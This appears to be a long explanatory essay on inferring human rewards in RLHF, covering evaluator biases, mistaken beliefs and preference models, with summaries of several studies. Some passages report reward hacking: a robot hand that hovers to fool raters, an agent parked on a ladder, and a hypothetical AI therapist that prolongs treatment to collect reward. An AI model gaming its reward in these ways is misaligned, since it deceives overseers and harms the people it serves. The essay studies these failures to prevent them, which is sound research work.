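With four equally likely weights, the observer starts with ln 4, or about 1.386, nats of uncertainty. Watching the far-sighted driver removes almost none of it. The figures for the three-step and five-step drivers are about what we would expect if two of the four weights sent the three-step driver off the road and one sent the five-step driver off. The short-sighted drivers' mistakes depend on what they want, so the observer can learn what they want from those mistakes.

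Chan and colleagues repeated the test with an approximate method that looks for the single most likely set of weights. For the three-step driver, its estimates pointed in almost the same direction as the true weights (a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means the same direction). For the seven-step driver, they pointed in a very different direction (0.35). However, the researchers started the search at the true weights, which no real system could do.

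A robot that only had to merge in the same traffic could copy the far-sighted driver without knowing her weights. The extra information matters when the robot has to act somewhere new. Chan and colleagues construct a case in which a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about her reward function, but a robot must know that function exactly to act well once the effects of its actions change.

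They conclude that developers should study biases, since it is probably easier to learn a model of people's irrationality than to make people act rationally. They also suggest training people to act irrationally, for instance short-sightedly, when demonstrating a task to a robot. Both proposals depend on knowing the bias well. A rough model was enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption, but they concede that a system needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

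### What an evaluator believes she saw

In RLHF, the rater usually judges someone else's behaviour, so she can be a perfect planner and still misunderstand what she is judging. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand holding it, and approved. If the system assumes they approved of what the hand actually did, it learns to hover in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose that the system infer what the evaluators believed, so that it attributes their approval to grasping and encourages the hand to grasp.

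They assume that a person judges behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball, and that each feature has a fixed worth to her. Two sums then describe the situation:

true score = Σ (how far each feature is present) × (its worth)

feedback = Σ (how far the evaluator believes each feature is present) × (its worth)

Suppose a clip shows a hand that never touches a ball, but an evaluator believes the hand grasps it and gives the clip 5 points. She cares about nothing else in the clip. A system that knows her belief infers that a grasp is worth 5 points. The clip's true score is 0 because it shows no grasp.

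This calculation works only for features that the evaluator sometimes believes are present. If the grip cracks the ball and she never notices in any clip, the developer can't learn from her feedback how much she minds cracked balls. Lang and Forré prove that the true scores can be derived from the feedback when her beliefs, taken across everything she sees, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. They allow the developer to probe her opinion of particular situations with simulations, so he could show her a plainly cracked ball.

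The theory first assumes that the developer knows everything about the evaluator's beliefs and needs to learn only how much each feature is worth. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features people use. They show that a broader list can replace this one if a linear formula translates it into the evaluator's features in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest that developers might get such a list from the internals of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

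The evaluator cannot check some features, such as whether an attempted mathematical proof is correct. Knowing that she values correct proofs is useful only if the system has some other way to tell which proofs are correct.

### Mistaking means for ends

A rater may also see everything correctly and judge a clip by what she expects to happen next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook more vegetables if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

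The usual preference model in RLHF scores a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Suppose a rater compares two clips that start in the same position and last one step. Any reward at the start is the same in both, so she picks the clip that ends in the more promising position. A system that assumes partial return can only fit her choice by assigning that position a higher reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of this kind, the learned reward of each state equals its value V, up to a constant. With longer clips, the system learns a mixture of reward and value.

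This error rewards an agent for making progress, which may seem harmless or even useful, but it is disastrous in a three-state example from Marklund and colleagues. In the waiting state, which is worth 0, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability at each step. It then reaches a stepping stone, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can reach the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the waiting state.

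Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 in 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. Under this function, going through the cycle earns about 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, which is the worst possible outcome.

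This is possible because the agent can't return to the goal often but can stay at the stepping stone for as long as it likes. Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on its way to a key that would complete the level. It stopped at the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist that learns to reward a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder for resisting an urge for a minute. A cured patient no longer needs therapy, so the system could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by curing him.

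The therapist is hypothetical, and the proof that even slight confusion leads to the worst outcome applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also think that their definition of confusion, a weighted average of reward and value, is probably too strict for real systems. The game shows that an agent can get stuck in this way, but not how often this happens outside games.

The remedy they build on is a better description of how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that a rater scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the value she places on the state where the clip ends:

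score = Σ r(s, a) + V(final state)

The system fits r and V together, then trains the agent on r alone. V represents the rater's expectations, which may be wrong. A chess player may prefer clips in which her side captures the queen because she expects to win from there. The system can attribute that preference to V and still learn that she only wants to win. If she judges clips only by the rewards inside them, the system can set V to zero everywhere and still fit her preferences. A regret-based model, which scores the quality of each decision in the clip, also reflects the rater's beliefs, but it recovers her reward function only if those beliefs are correct.

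Marklund and Van Roy prove that r and V can be separated in this way if the rater always chooses the clip whose imagined continuation she prefers and imagines that a clip's effects on the future eventually fade. They tested this on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that a robot leaving one edge would reappear at the opposite edge, so the two gave different answers about the same clips. The system recovered the same reward function from both.

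The system needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the rewards' range, on a grid with only 25 squares. When the researchers gave the simulated rater's expectations more weight, learning slowed further. They could avoid most of this slowdown by showing her only pairs of clips that end on the same square. Her expectations then add the same amount to both scores and cancel out, so the system can learn the rewards without working out what she believes.

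## The view that inference needs a descriptive model and action a prescriptive one

Marklund and Van Roy's system uses a rater's expectations to explain her answers, but not to train the agent. It has one model of how she judges and another of what the agent should do. Reward inference in general can be divided the same way, using a descriptive model to infer what a person wants and a prescriptive model to choose actions that get it for her.

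### Two planners in four steps

Take the driver who uses the ring road on 80% of mornings because she wrongly believes that it saves five minutes.

1. The system records her choices.
2. It assumes a descriptive planner, which uses the travel times she believes.
3. It looks for the reward function that makes her choices most probable under that planner. It finds that she wants a short journey and has no special liking for the ring road.
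4. It gives this reward function to a rational planner, which uses the real travel times and picks the other road every morning.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

inferred reward = the r that maximises P(choices | r, descriptive planner)

action = the a that maximises Q(s, a), computed from the inferred r and the real probabilities

If the system skips the descriptive planner and assumes that she knows the real travel times, it wrongly infers from her error that she prefers the ring road, and the rational planner sends her there.

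Now suppose the system correctly infers that she wants to save time but also uses the descriptive planner to act. It sends her down the slower road on 80% of mornings because it plans with her travel times rather than the real ones. Giving this system the real times would fix the problem, but it would not help the system that skipped the descriptive planner, which already has them.

Ordinary RLHF already has this structure, with a descriptive planner that contains only noise. People who want to model biases think the planner should include those too. The disagreement matters because of the fourth step. The agent will correct whatever the modeller puts into the planner, and it will pursue whatever she leaves out as if the person wanted it.

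An assistant can plan rationally without assuming that the person it helps will act rationally. The Naive walker in Evans and colleagues' example prefers the café to the doughnuts but gives in when she reaches the doughnut shop. An assistant that expected her to stick to her plan would suggest the short route, and she would end up with doughnuts, worth 2 to her before discounting. If it predicted that she would give in, it would suggest the detour and get her to the café, worth 8. The assistant ranks the outcomes by what she wants, but it needs the descriptive model to predict which outcome its advice will produce.

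### A bet that two models explain equally well

The driver's mistake is easy to call a mistake because a clock can settle it. A bet is harder.

Suppose someone accepts a coin-toss bet that wins 150 or loses 100 in 27% of the cases where it is offered. If declining is worth 0 and β = 0.04, the Boltzmann formula gives the bet a value of 25 × ln(27/73), or about −25.

One modeller assumes she counts losses double when she decides. If winning 150 has a reward of 150 and losing 100 has a reward of −L, then the bet is worth 75 − L to her as she decides, since half of 2L is L. Setting this equal to −25 gives L = 100, so her reward is the amount of money. Another modeller, who assumes she is noisily rational, sets 75 − L/2 equal to −25 and gets L = 200.

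| | She counts losses double | She is noisily rational |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward for winning 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Inferred reward for losing 100 | −100 | −200 |
| Value of the bet as she decides | −25 | −25 |
| Predicted acceptance rate | 27% | 27% |
| Value of the bet to a rational planner | +25 | −25 |
| What the agent does for her | Accepts | Declines |

The two models make the same prediction, but they lead the agent to do opposite things. More bets of this kind would not separate them, because doubling the weight of every loss in the planner has the same effect on her choices as doubling the cost of every loss in the reward function. (Whether any behaviour could separate them is a more general problem, with its own proof.)

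Accepting is right only if her loss aversion is a mistake. If she only wants money and overreacts to losses, an agent that declines costs her an average of 25 per offer. If losing 100 really is twice as bad for her as the amount suggests, perhaps because she would miss the rent, an agent that accepts leaves her worse off by an average of 25 units of reward per offer. Both readings fit the formula, so someone has to decide which one to use.

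The example also shows why an agent should not keep the bias and remove only the noise. Suppose she does want only money. Over 100 offers, she accepts about 27 and gains 675 on average, while a rational planner accepts them all and gains 2,500. An agent that counts losses double and chooses without noise declines every offer and gains nothing. It does worse than she does because only her lapses led her to accept good bets.

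### The precedent in decision analysis

Decision analysts have faced the same problem. Before recommending a treatment, an analyst has to measure the utility of each outcome, meaning how good it would be for the patient, and she often does this by asking about gambles. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, observed that analysts traditionally used expected utility theory both to interpret the answers and to calculate the best decision. People's answers violate the theory, so the measured utilities are biased, even if the theory is right for calculating the decision.

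There are two common ways to elicit a patient's utilities. In the certainty equivalence method, the patient names a sure outcome that she finds as good as a given gamble. In the probability equivalence method, she is given a sure outcome and names the chance of success that would make a gamble equally good. Under expected utility theory, the two methods should give the same utilities, but in practice the results differ systematically.

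A simplified case shows how loss aversion could produce the gap. Immediate death has a utility of 0 and 40 years of life has a utility of 1. The analyst asks how many years for certain would be as good as an even chance of 40 years or immediate death, and the patient answers 15. This gives 15 years a utility of 0.5. The analyst then asks what chance of 40 years, with immediate death as the alternative, would be as good as 15 years for certain. The patient should answer 50%, but she answers 67%, which gives 15 years a utility of 0.67.

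In the second question, the patient may treat the 15 years as something she already has and could lose. If u is the utility of 15 years and she counts losses double, she names the probability p at which

p · (1 − u) = 2 · (1 − p) · u

With p = 2/3, the solution is u = 0.5, so the two answers now agree.

The correction can change the advice. Suppose an operation offers a 60% chance of 40 years of life and a 40% chance of death, and the patient will live for 15 years without it. The operation has an expected utility of 0.6. An analyst who took the answer of 67% as a utility of 0.67 for the 15 years would advise against the operation, while one who used the corrected utility of 0.5 would recommend it.

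Bleichrodt and colleagues propose quantitative corrections for both methods, based on prospect theory, a descriptive theory of choice under risk that includes loss aversion and people's tendency to weight probabilities incorrectly. They then use the corrected utilities in expected utility theory to find the best decision. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancies between the two methods.

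That is decent evidence for the corrections, because an aversion that appears or disappears depending on how the question is asked is hard to interpret as a settled preference of the patient. The evidence is not conclusive, since two methods can agree and still share a bias. Bleichrodt and colleagues also recommend the corrected utilities when the analyst cannot hold interactive sessions with the client to remove the biases. A system that learns from recorded behaviour usually cannot hold such sessions, but an assistant that can ask questions might be able to.

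### Choosing what to assume and what to infer

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, give a general formalism for this kind of inference. A planner F takes a setting and a list of parameters θ and produces behaviour. The parameters can include the reward function, the discount factor, the person's beliefs and any biases. The investigator divides the list into parameters that she fixes and parameters that she wants to learn. An inverse planner G then works backwards:

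behaviour = F(setting, θ_fixed, θ_learned)

θ_learned = G(behaviour, θ_fixed)

G usually tries different values of θ_learned, generates the behaviour that each would produce, and keeps the value whose behaviour comes closest to what the person did. The investigator has to make some assumptions about the planner, because nobody can infer anything useful from behaviour without them.

Jarrett and colleagues call the fixed parameters "normative" and the learned ones "descriptive", so the reward function can be either. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fixes the planner at perfect or noisy rationality and learns the reward function. Jarrett and colleagues are more interested in the opposite case, where the investigator specifies what a doctor ought to aim for and learns how the doctor's behaviour falls short.

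They built a planner with three adjustable traits. *Flexibility* is how closely the person's choices follow the value of each action, much like β in the Boltzmann formula. *Optimism* is how far her beliefs about the world lean towards what would be good for her. *Adaptivity* is how readily she changes her beliefs when new evidence surprises her.

In a simulation, a doctor must decide whether a patient is ill. Half of all patients are ill, and each test is right 70% of the time and costs 1. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one costs 36. By Bayes' rule, two positive tests put the chance of illness at 84%, and three put it at 93%. An unbiased doctor waited for the third positive test before declaring the patient ill. An optimistic doctor overreacted to the evidence and stopped after two. A non-adaptive doctor weighed the evidence correctly but was satisfied with less of it, so he also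 stopped after two.

Jarrett and colleagues gave the system the correct rewards and used it to infer the traits, and it distinguished the two biased doctors. They then inferred the doctors' rewards from the same behaviour using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that both doctors were rational. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.60 times the reward for a correct one, but the method estimated a ratio of 2.70 for the optimistic doctor and 2.60 for the non-adaptive one. It had attributed two different errors to nearly the same false preference, a relative indifference to misdiagnosis. A diagnostic aid that planned perfectly with these estimates would underestimate the penalty for a wrong diagnosis by a quarter or more, so it would tend to stop testing too early, as the doctors did.

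A method can also make the opposite mistake and interpret a preference as an error. Jarrett and colleagues applied their method to the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, to see how clinicians decided whether to order an MRI scan. They set the rewards themselves, with a penalty of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for reaching more than 90% certainty about the patient's condition. The clinicians appeared much less optimistic about women, patients over 75 and patients with a genetic risk factor than about patients in general. But they may have thought it more important to detect dementia in some of these groups. A method with fixed rewards would have to attribute this preference to a difference in beliefs or in some other trait.

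Jarrett and colleagues describe the inferred traits as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and make no claim about how clinicians actually think. This is enough for comparing clinicians with a chosen standard, but it is a weaker basis for overruling them, because a different split between traits and rewards might fit the records just as well.

### Learning a person's mistakes on known tasks

A system can learn a person's biases from tasks with known goals before it infers their unknown rewards. Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards in this way to measure β. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used them to learn people's mistaken beliefs about the effects of their own actions.

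Someone who skids on an icy road may have steered correctly for a dry one. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person plans nearly optimally, with some Boltzmann noise, but from mistaken beliefs about the effects of actions. In the equation for an action's value Q, they replace the real transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) with the ones the person believes, T(s′ | s, a).

The researchers set the task, so the system is given r and searches for the T that makes the person's actions most probable. It cannot learn T by observing what happens after each action, because those outcomes depend on how the world works, and T describes how she thinks it works.

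One task is not enough, because a system that only sees someone heading for one target can explain everything she does by supposing that she thinks every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They also try assuming that she expects only outcomes that some action could really produce, so she can be wrong only about which action produces which outcome.

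Once the system has learned T, it can use T to infer rewards on new tasks. Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated people on a grid. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the people understood the world correctly, failed to learn the right rewards. The same method succeeded when it used the learned T. Learning the rewards and the beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

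The system can also help someone without inferring her rewards at all. When she presses a key, it uses T to work out what she expects to happen, then chooses the action most likely to make that happen in reality:

action = the a that minimises D(T(s′ | s, key pressed) ‖ P(s′ | s, a))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This approach corrects one part of her planner, her beliefs about what the controls do, and leaves her goals and her attitude to risk alone. A developer who is unsure whether loss aversion is a mistake could similarly correct only the errors she is sure about.

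Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags with a main engine and two side thrusters. Most players found it very hard. They flew as though they underestimated gravity, and often hit the ground. The system inferred that they were playing a slower game than the real one, and it adjusted their commands to match. With its help, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. They also rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including these:

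| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The system often replaced players' commands, yet players felt it carried out their intentions far better. The difference in the first row was not statistically significant.

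This is the most direct evidence for the two-model view, because real people did better by their own account when a system modelled their errors and then corrected them. But players still crashed often, the study was small, and the goal was known, so the system did not have to infer what anyone wanted. The help also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. A slower craft is easier to fly, so the improvement does not prove that false beliefs caused the crashes. Reddy and colleagues suggest that some people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute.

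### Do good predictors make good choosers?

If the model that best predicts people's choices were also best at choosing, a system could use it for both inference and action. Two studies from 2026 examined whether language models that predict people well also choose well. Neither tests reward inference, because no model had to infer what a person wanted and then act on that person's behalf.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to give responses people approve of, typically with RLHF or a similar method. The researchers showed both models the history of a game up to a human player's decision, then recorded the probability each model assigned to the possible decisions. The 10,050 human decisions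 came from bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games and from repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

The base model's probabilities correlated better with what people did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Giving both models identically formatted prompts reduced this advantage to about five to one. In the bargaining and negotiation games, telling the models to predict what a human would do made no real difference.

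Shapira and colleagues think the cause lies in how RLHF changes a model. In theory, the training multiplies the original probability of each response by an exponential function of its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / τ)

where a smaller τ lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose a base model thinks a player equally likely to forgive a broken promise or to retaliate, and raters' approval makes forgiving worth one unit more. At τ = 0.5, the aligned model gives forgiving a probability of 88%. People who have just lost money to a cheat are not nearly so forgiving.

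The aligned models were better predictors in simpler settings. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won 61 to 32 in the first round, before the players had any history, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. So the gap between predicting people and giving approved answers depends heavily on the situation. The aligned models had the advantage on the lotteries, which are the closest of these tests to the coin-toss bet.

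Shapira and colleagues conclude that a developer must choose between a "model *of* human behavior or a model *for* human use". This distinction is close to the one between descriptive and prescriptive models, but they use "normative" both for behaviour that raters approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and for the predictions of game theory. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory predicts that both players will betray each other, which raters would not call cooperative. Neither standard specifies what would be best for a particular player, given her own reward function.

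In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested models on 24 tasks from psychology experiments. Most were "System One" models, which pick from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. In three of the tasks, Hou measured both how well a model did the task and how well it predicted what people did.

One was a card-sorting test, where the player works out a hidden rule from feedback and notices when it changes. A model called Nox made the most correct choices of the seven open models, at 32.1%, but it predicted people worse than a model that gave all four options equal probability. The best predictor was Minitaur, which its developer had trained on human behaviour. These differences are small. Guessing at random gives 25% correct, people got 50%, and Minitaur predicted people only slightly better than the equal-probability model. When Hou made every model choose the option it rated most probable,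 Minitaur also made the most correct choices.

In a planning task, Qwen, a general-purpose model, earned more than any other open model by looking at nearly all the available information, but it predicted people's behavior poorly. The comparison isn't fair, because people had to pay for each piece of information and the models got it free when they played.

In the third task, the player chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Nox was the best open model at both playing and predicting. People picked the option they knew less about 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices left than when they had one, because what they learned would be more useful. Nox predicted well on average, but neither it nor any other model Hou tested predicted an increase of more than 2.6 points. A developer who picked a descriptive planner by its average accuracy would miss this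 error, and her system might infer that people like the unfamiliar option when they are choosing it to learn about it.

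## The view that people's answers should be brought to a prescribed model

A developer who can't find a model that fits people's answers can try to get people to answer according to a preference model she has chosen. She builds the learning algorithm on that model and designs the raters' training and questions so that they answer as the algorithm assumes. She tries to set part of the rater's planner herself, instead of having to discover it as someone who models biases does, so that only the reward function remains to be inferred.

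Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in five experiments, with mixed results. They meant to leave people's reward functions as they were.

### Three ways to score a clip

The raters in these experiments compare two short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider three preference models, which all use the logistic curve and differ only in the score they give each clip.

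*Partial return* adds up the rewards inside the clip:

partial return = Σ r(s, a)

*Regret* adds up how far each move falls short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The asterisks mean that the values assume optimal behaviour from then on. A clip containing only optimal moves has zero regret, and the rater tends to prefer the clip with less regret.

*Change in expected return* compares the vehicle's prospects before and after the clip, and counts what it earned on the way:

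change in expected return = Σ r(s, a) + V*(final state) − V*(first state)

In one of the paper's examples, each move has a reward of −1, each coin has a reward of 1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 50 and ends the task. To illustrate with invented routes, suppose a van starts six moves from the goal and can collect each coin once. In one clip it drives three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, and in the other it drives three moves towards the goal and collects none.

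| | Away from the goal, two coins | Towards the goal, no coins |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Value of the first state | 44 | 44 |
| Value of the final state | 41 | 47 |
| Change in expected return | −4 | 0 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

A rater who follows partial return picks the clip with the coins 88% of the time, while one who follows regret picks the other clip 98% of the time. An algorithm that assumes partial return would treat the second rater's answers as evidence that coins are bad or that driving towards the goal is rewarding in itself.

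Regret here is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. This is always true when actions have deterministic outcomes, but the two can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 1,000, so it loses 1 on average.

| | Ticket that wins | Ticket that loses | No ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 998 | −2 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | 998 | −2 | 0 |
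| Regret | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Buying the ticket is the same mistake whether or not it wins, so the regret is the same. The other two scores are higher if the ticket wins, even though winning is luck.

Change in expected return resembles the bootstrapped return that Marklund and Van Roy proposed, but unlike theirs, it assumes a rater who knows how the world works and expects optimal behaviour after the clip.

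### Why regret is a candidate

Knox and colleagues judged candidate preference models by identifiability to decide which one raters should ideally follow. A model meets this criterion if, when raters give unlimited answers covering every possible pair of clips, any reward function that best fits those answers has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

The regret model passes this test. A clip has zero regret exactly when all its moves are optimal, so raters rank the optimal clips highest. Any reward function that reproduces their answers must rank the same clips highest and therefore recommend the same moves. The proof works with or without noise in the answers, but it guarantees the right behaviour only in the task that the raters judged. Two reward functions that agree on that task may disagree if it changes, for example when a road closes.

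Even unlimited answers based on partial return can fail to show which action is better. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who follows partial return without noise gives the same answers in both cases, because she prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. A rater who follows regret prefers both gambling clips, even the losing one, to the safe clip when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe clip to both when the prize is 9.

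Noise in her answers would fix the problem with partial return in this example, because how often she gave each answer would then indicate how large the prize is. Noise doesn't help with tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the rater's answers stay the same. But if the reward was −1 per step, it is now +1, and the best policy under the new reward is to avoid the goal forever.

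Knox and colleagues also point out that one-step clips can't reveal the discount factor under partial return, because such clips contain no later rewards to discount. In the best-known uses of RLHF on language models, people have compared single replies, which count as one-step clips.

Regret also described people better than partial return did. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 answers from 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game, then measured how well each model predicted them. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. When there were few answers to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with partial return. With many answers, both models always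 led to near-optimal driving. Some of the comparisons were included only to help partial return, which did worse than driving at random without them.

A probability of 57% still means a poor description of people. Under the regret model, a rater recognises good decisions and prefers them to lucky bad ones, and the researchers had designed their game so that bad moves are easy to spot and the best moves are hard to find. They suggested that later work could nudge people towards the regret model instead of only looking for a better description of them.

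### Moving people towards the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same game. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses 1 per move on ordinary roads and 2 on brick roads. The subjects learned these rewards, practised driving and then compared up to 50 pairs of clips. Each experiment included a control group that was not pushed towards any model.

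The researchers tried three methods: showing subjects each clip's score under the target model, training them to work out the score themselves, and changing only the wording of the question. They then repeated the training experiment with a new game for the comparisons, and the rewording experiment with a game that involved chance.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the target model's choice, and whether the learned reward function led to near-optimal driving more often or less often than the control group's did. Near-optimal driving scores above 0.9, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1.

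| Method | Target model | Matching answers, control | Matching answers, with the method | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
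| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Rewording, with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Rewording, with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing subjects the score brought their answers closer to the target model, both for partial return and for regret, even though nobody told them to use it. The partial return group had 39 subjects, the regret group had 43 and the control group had 42. But a developer can show these scores only if she already knows the reward function, and then she doesn't need to infer it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this experiment as a proof of concept.

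Training doesn't require showing people the true rewards while they answer. Ten subjects per group learned either to add up the "score so far", which is partial return, or to work out the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips from the same starting point by regret. They practised with feedback and learned what to ignore. The partial return group, for example, was told to ignore how well the van looked likely to do later. In the main session, subjects were asked directly about the score they had learned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question. The sessions took about twice as long as those without training.

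Training towards partial return made the answers fit the model better but made the learned reward function worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the training interventions improved the learned reward functions, but their table of results contradicts this. They trace the failure, at least in part, to the constant that partial return can't detect. Raters can reveal that constant only by comparing clips of different lengths, and the randomly generated clips lacked suitable examples that reached the destination early. When they added 50 such comparisons, with answers computed from the model, the results improved for every group.

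One result counts against the idea that people's answers should match the algorithm's model. When the algorithm assumed partial return, it learned good reward functions from people trained to follow regret, whose answers were more informative, and poor ones from people trained to follow partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer a possible explanation. An algorithm that assumes partial return when the answers follow regret learns to score each move by how far it falls short of the best move. An agent that maximises this score makes the best moves in that game, even though the score isn't the reward function.

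In practice, a developer would train raters on one task and then ask them about another whose rewards she doesn't know. To test whether the training transfers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then collected answers about a spaceship game with different rewards. Training towards partial return also brought answers about the new game closer to partial return, but training towards regret left answers no closer to regret than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to fatigue. On a scale from 1 to 7, the regret group rated the difficulty of concentrating at 2.4 and their skill at working out the score at 4.6, compared with 1.2 and 6.0 in the partial return group. The control group's answers were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

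The regret group's answers still produced better reward functions than the control group's. A closer fit to the model can't explain this, because the regret group's answers fit it no more closely. With ten people per group, chance is one plausible explanation.

Rewording the question is the easiest method to apply, and it had the weakest effect. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking nine subjects "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their answers significantly towards the partial return model. Asking another nine "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference, and slightly fewer of their answers matched the regret model than in the control group.

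The game with chance contained tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so entering one was worth the risk only when the van was far from its destination. The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would make people judge by change in expected return. The question had no significant effect on that, but moved people significantly towards judging by regret. A developer who trusted the wording would have fitted the wrong model, and could not have discovered the error from the answers without knowing the reward function.

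These results come only from people who passed checks on understanding and attention. The researchers discarded the data of 19 out of 49 subjects in the first training experiment and 33 out of 60 in the first rewording experiment. The significance tests also treat each answer as an independent observation, though each person gave about 50, so the tests probably overstate how certain the effects are.

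### What a rater should expect of the agent

Regret measures each move assuming optimal play afterwards, which is a strange standard for an agent that won't play optimally. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A perfect driver should take the cliff road, but a clumsy one should not. If a rater approves of the cliff road because she imagines perfect driving, but training produces a clumsy driver, the car may go over the edge.

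Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy that the rater believes the agent will follow:

score = Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)], with Q and V computed for the policy the rater expects

They define the ideal belief by its results. For a fixed set of clips, some way of answering leads to the best policy that training can produce, and the ideal beliefs are the ones that lead a rater to answer that way. Nobody can compute them in practice, but they allow a bound on the cost of being wrong. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most

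δ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 10. The proof assumes one-step clips, noiseless answers and an agent that can learn each state separately.

They also simulated raters judging an agent that had to cross a grid with cliffs and made some of its moves at random. When the agent made no random moves, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while raters who thought half its moves were random produced 3.47. When half its moves were random, raters who knew this produced −7.36, while raters who thought none were random produced −8.45. The correct belief was best at three of the four noise levels. At the other, where a tenth of the moves were random, raters did better by assuming that none were (3.11 against 1.47). In this grid, assuming no random moves when half were random lowered the return by 1.09, much less than the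 4.45 lost by the opposite mistake.

People's beliefs about an agent affect their answers. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car obeying the rules, a second group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. The group that saw the crashes gave more cautious answers than the group that saw the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only the answers in which participants said they were extremely confident.

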